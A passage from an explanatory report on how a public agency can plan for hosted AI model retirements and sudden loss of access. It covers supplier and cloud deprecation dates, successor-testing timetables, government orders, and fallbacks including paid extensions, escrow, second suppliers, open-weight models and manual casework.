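These lifespans are short compared with a government contract. Suppose the agency signs for five years and each model lasts 14 months. The agency would need five models even if it adopted each one on the day of release. If it waited three months each time so that other customers could find the worst faults, it would get 11 months from each and need six. The contract price and the testing budget should allow for four or five replacements.

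### Dates set by integrators and cloud companies

An integrator can drop a model months before the model company does. GitHub (2026) announced on 31 July that its coding assistant, Copilot, would stop offering Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 1 September. Customers had 32 days' notice, and Anthropic kept running the model for another 90 days. T-Systems' *Scheduled for Retirement* lists 30 November 2026 as the end date for Claude Sonnet 5 on the company's AI service, although Anthropic has said it won't retire the model before 30 June 2027.

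An integrator has good reasons to drop a model before the model company does, since every extra model is one more to test and support. But an agency that checked only Anthropic's dates would have badly overestimated how long it had. The contract could require the integrator to keep the approved model for as long as the model company offers it, or to give six months' notice before dropping it sooner.

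Cloud companies also set their own retirement dates. Microsoft listed 1 October 2026 for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, more than three months before OpenAI's date for the same version. Anthropic emails customers who use a retiring model through its own API, but advises customers on any cloud platform to check the dates themselves. The agency's software can do some of this checking. For example, OpenAI's API can return a shutdown date for each model, which a program could look up every morning.

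A supplier may also release a successor that an agency cannot use. *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1*, a post on Google's developer forum, describes a Google Cloud customer that needed all processing to stay in Canada. The recommended replacements seemed to run only in the United States, in the European Union or on Google's global service. Google Cloud made Gemini 3.8 Flash available in Canada on 9 November 2026, after the month in which Gemini 2.5 Flash was due to enter its extended period. Before signing, an agency with similar rules should ask whether the supplier will offer successors in the same region and how soon after release.

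### Sixty-one days to replace Claude Sonnet 4.5

Claude Sonnet 4.5 retired on 30 November 2026, 61 days after Anthropic gave notice on 30 September. If the benefits tool had run on it through an integrator that took five business days to pass on the notice, the agency would have learned of the retirement on 7 October. That would have left it 54 days, or 34 working days excluding weekends and three US federal holidays.

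The timetable below assumes that the agency already has its 600 test cases and that four caseworkers each score 25 drafts a day. They score one draft from each of the two models for each case, or 1,200 drafts in total. Security checks run at the same time as the scoring.

| Dates | Working days | Work |
|---|---|---|
| 8–14 October | 4 | The integrator provides the successor and removes settings it rejects |
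| 15–28 October | 10 | Developers try the old prompt and repair it, using cases outside the test suite |
| 29 October–16 November | 12 | Caseworkers score 1,200 drafts |
| 17–18 November | 2 | Two people try to make the tool fail |
| 19–20 November | 2 | Reviewers check the results and an official decides |
| 23–27 November | 4 | Spare |

The plan fits the time available only if the successor passes the first time. If it failed on 16 November, the agency would have eight working days left. Scoring 600 new drafts from a repaired version would take six of those days, leaving the developers two to find and fix the fault and the official none to consider the result. The two weeks in which caseworkers record every correction would also run past 30 November. If they found a serious new error in the second week, the agency could no longer go back to the old model.

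The successor Anthropic recommended, Claude Sonnet 5.5, would have been almost unknown, because it had apparently been released only two days before the notice. Its earliest retirement date, 28 September 2027, suggests this, since Anthropic generally sets that date a year after release for recent models. Like Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 5.5 rejects any change to the temperature, so the integrator would have had to remove that setting if the tool used it.

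The week lost to the integrator matters because it takes up five of the 39 working days between the notice and the shutdown. The agency could save far more time by not waiting for a notice. Claude Sonnet 5 had been available since about the end of June, so the agency could have tested it in July and August and switched to it in September.

That would have created a different problem, because Anthropic promises to keep Sonnet 5 only until the end of June 2027, about three months before the agency's next autumn upgrade. The newest model is promised for the longest time but has the shortest record of use. For the benefits tool, a slightly older model is probably still the better choice, provided the agency has the staff to upgrade early if a retirement notice arrives in the spring.

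### The shorter window in a government cloud

The agency might have much less time to compare two models if it uses Microsoft's separate cloud for US government customers. Microsoft makes the replacement available there only about 30 days before the old model retires. That is about 21 working days, and repairing the prompt and scoring the drafts took 22 in the timetable above.

Government customers also get less time with each model. The 18-month life starts when Microsoft launches the model in its commercial cloud, so a model that reaches the government cloud six months later has only 12 months left. Once a model is a year old, new customers can't deploy it. Microsoft counts each subscription (a billing account) separately, so an agency that opened a new one for testing would count as a new customer.

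Microsoft suggests testing the replacement in the commercial cloud, where it appears about 90 days before the retirement. The agency has already removed names and claim numbers from its test cases, so its security staff might allow this. But the commercial and government clouds don't always get the same replacement. When a version of GPT-4o retired on 31 March 2026, Microsoft moved commercial customers to GPT-5.1 and government customers to GPT-4.1. An agency that had spent three months testing GPT-5.1 would have started April with a model it hadn't tested. If the 18-month rule applied to GPT-4.1, which dates from April 2025, the agency would have faced another replacement that October.

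Before that switch, even many commercial customers couldn't test GPT-5.1 in the type of regional deployment they used, because Microsoft didn't offer it there. They could turn off automatic upgrades, and the tool would then stop working on the retirement date. That is safer for benefit letters, because everyone notices an outage and caseworkers can write the letters themselves, whereas an untested model could send out wrong appeal deadlines for weeks.

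### When a government ends access

All these timetables assume that the supplier is free to keep its promise. In June 2026, US Commerce Department export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, including Claude Fable 5, for 19 days. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, described the episode in October 2026 in an analysis of what it considers a licensing system in practice. An agency that used one of these models to send 1,000 letters a week would have had about 2,700 waiting when the models came back.

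A government can also stop a buyer from using a model. Early in 2026 the US government ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The model keeps working for everyone else, and the supplier may be eager to help, but the agency is no longer allowed to use it. A court may later overturn such an order, but claimants still need their letters in the meantime.

Customers need to prepare differently for the two kinds of order. When Commerce acted in June, a Fable 5 customer that had tested one of Anthropic's older models could have switched to it. Switching would not have helped under the order to agencies, and neither would buying the same model through Amazon or Google.

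No supplier can promise to keep providing a model when the law forbids it. OpenAI's published policy allows exceptions to its notice periods, and Microsoft's allows an "emergency retirement". Contracts also commonly excuse a supplier when a government order prevents it from performing, so the agency would probably get no compensation for the backlog.

A supplier's promise of 60 days' notice is still worth having because most losses will be ordinary retirements. After a sudden loss, the agency should have the right to stop paying and to end the contract from the first day, and the supplier should return the agency's prompts and records. These terms don't replace the model's work, such as drafting letters, so the agency has to arrange a substitute itself.

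### What each fallback needs

| Fallback | Hardware | Rights | Rehearsal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extended access | None | The supplier's agreement on price and end date | None beyond the usual weekly test | Useless against a government order |
| Weights in escrow | Enough chips to run the model | A licence to run it, and agreed terms for release | A complete trial installation | Major suppliers are unlikely to agree |
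| Second supplier | None | A contract and security approval already in force | Regular tests and some live letters | One order may cover both suppliers |
| Open-weight model | Chips the agency owns or rents | A licence that allows official use | The full test suite and a day of live use | Needs staff who can run it |
| Manual working | Ordinary office computers | None | Regular days without the tool | Needs many more caseworkers |

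#### Paying for more time

Some suppliers sell extra time with an old model. Barking Iguana's *Exam Room · Advanced Generative AI Developer*, a developer's blog post, describes a period of "public extended access" for models that Amazon launched on Bedrock before 7 September 2026, during which the model company sets the price. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has cost $6 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens on those terms since December 2025. The price can change again during the period, though AWS promises a warning first in its *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*.

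The agency could afford those rates. If each of its 50,000 letters a year used 20,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, a full year would cost $7,500 and three months less than $1,900, while a single retest costs $8,000. But the agency can't count on the offer. For newer models, AWS's *Model lifecycle* mentions only private arrangements with the model company, which a small agency probably couldn't negotiate. OpenAI may sell dedicated capacity after a shutdown "in some cases", and Microsoft grants no extensions.

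The US Navy bought time in a similar way in 2015, when it paid Microsoft to keep supporting Windows XP, which the Navy had not finished replacing. Without the contract, Windows XP would have kept running on the Navy's computers, although nobody would have fixed new security flaws. A hosted model stops working when it is retired, so the buyer has to arrange the extension before the retirement date. The buyer should also set a firm date for leaving, because extra time makes it easy to put off the move.

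#### Escrow and preserved weights

In an escrow arrangement, a third party holds a copy of something valuable and releases it if an agreed event occurs, such as the supplier's bankruptcy. Buyers have long used escrow for the source code of ordinary software, but it would be hard to use for a large hosted model. The model company has strong reason to refuse, because the weights are among its most valuable property. Even if it agreed, the agency would also need the serving software and filters, suitable chips, and more staff than its two AI specialists. A government order against the model might well forbid the release too.

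Escrow makes more sense for the mine-hunting drone. The navy already has the weights on board, but if the supplier closed, the navy could not train the model to recognise a new type of mine. It could ask for the training images, the training code and the exact software versions to be held in escrow. It should then have another contractor retrain the model from that material once, because untested escrow packages often lack something essential.

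Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models for the long term, and hopes to make past models available again "at some point". It says it retires models to free capacity for new ones, and storing the weights doesn't provide the capacity to run them. The purposes of the commitment also include research and the possible welfare of the models. Anthropic interviews models before they retire, and after a trial with Claude Sonnet 3.6 it published a pilot page of guidance for users who have to switch.

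None of this gives a customer a right to use an old model. Preserved weights could still help if a court wanted to know how the model would have handled a disputed claim. The agency could ask for the right to have an independent expert run the archived model in such a case. Granting that right would cost Anthropic far less than keeping the model in service.

#### A second supplier

A second supplier protects the agency against the most kinds of loss without requiring it to run a model itself. The agency needs a signed contract, security approval, a prompt written for the second model and passing results on the same test suite. If it begins any of this on the day the first model disappears, it faces the same 34-day timetable, but with no model to use in the meantime.

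The agency also has to use the backup model for some of its real letters. On Bedrock, a customer who goes 15 days without using a model marked for retirement may lose access to it. Google's developer API restricted the Gemini 2.5 models in September 2026 to people who had actively used them before. The agency could send 50 of its 1,000 weekly letters to the backup, which would keep the account active and let caseworkers learn the model's typical mistakes. It could then use the backup for every letter on one day each quarter, to find out whether the account's usage limits allow the full volume.

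The two suppliers need to be independent enough that a single event is unlikely to remove both. Two integrators may both have built on Claude, and two different models may run in the same cloud region or come from companies subject to the same export rules. The models' retirement dates should also be well apart. An agency whose main model was GPT-5, due to stop on 11 December 2026, would have been unwise to rely on Claude Opus 4.5 as its backup, since that model is due to retire six weeks later, on 22 January 2027.

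A second supplier is close to essential for the cyber-defence team. Analysts can't read every alert by hand during an attack, and an attacker who knew the tool was down might choose that moment to strike.

#### An open-weight fallback

An open-weight model is the most durable substitute because nobody can remotely withdraw weights the agency has already downloaded. It may draft worse letters than the main model. That could be acceptable for three weeks if caseworkers check every draft and the model handles only simple awards, but the agency needs to run the test suite on it beforehand to know which letters the model can draft reliably.

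Keeping chips idle for an emergency is expensive. The agency could instead store the weights and a tested installation, and rent machines when it needs them. It should practise this at least once a year and time it. During a sudden loss, thousands of other customers may try to rent the same machines, so a larger department may find it worth paying to reserve them.

Running a supplier's product on site can give a buyer less control over updates than holding open weights. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms* cover a version of Google's cloud that works without an outside connection. Customers who operate it themselves must install each new release within 30 days of Google's notice, which could surprise a defence buyer that chose the system expecting to control its own updates.

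#### Working without the tool

The benefits agency can go back to having caseworkers write the letters if it still has enough people who know how. It sends about 200 letters each working day. If checking a draft takes 15 minutes and writing a letter from scratch takes 40, the work needs about seven caseworkers with the tool and 19 without it. An agency that has cut its staff to seven because of the tool will not find 12 more caseworkers in a week.

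Standard templates for award letters would close part of the gap and leave caseworkers free to write the refusals. The agency also needs a rule for which claims to decide first. People with no other income should probably get their decisions before people who are only waiting for a rate change, even if the second group has waited longer.

These arrangements need practice as much as a backup model does. Caseworkers hired after the tool arrived may never have written a refusal. Working without the tool one day a month would keep caseworkers in practice and let managers find out, before an outage, how many letters the office can produce. At 40 minutes a letter, seven caseworkers working seven-hour days would finish about 73 of that day's 200 letters.
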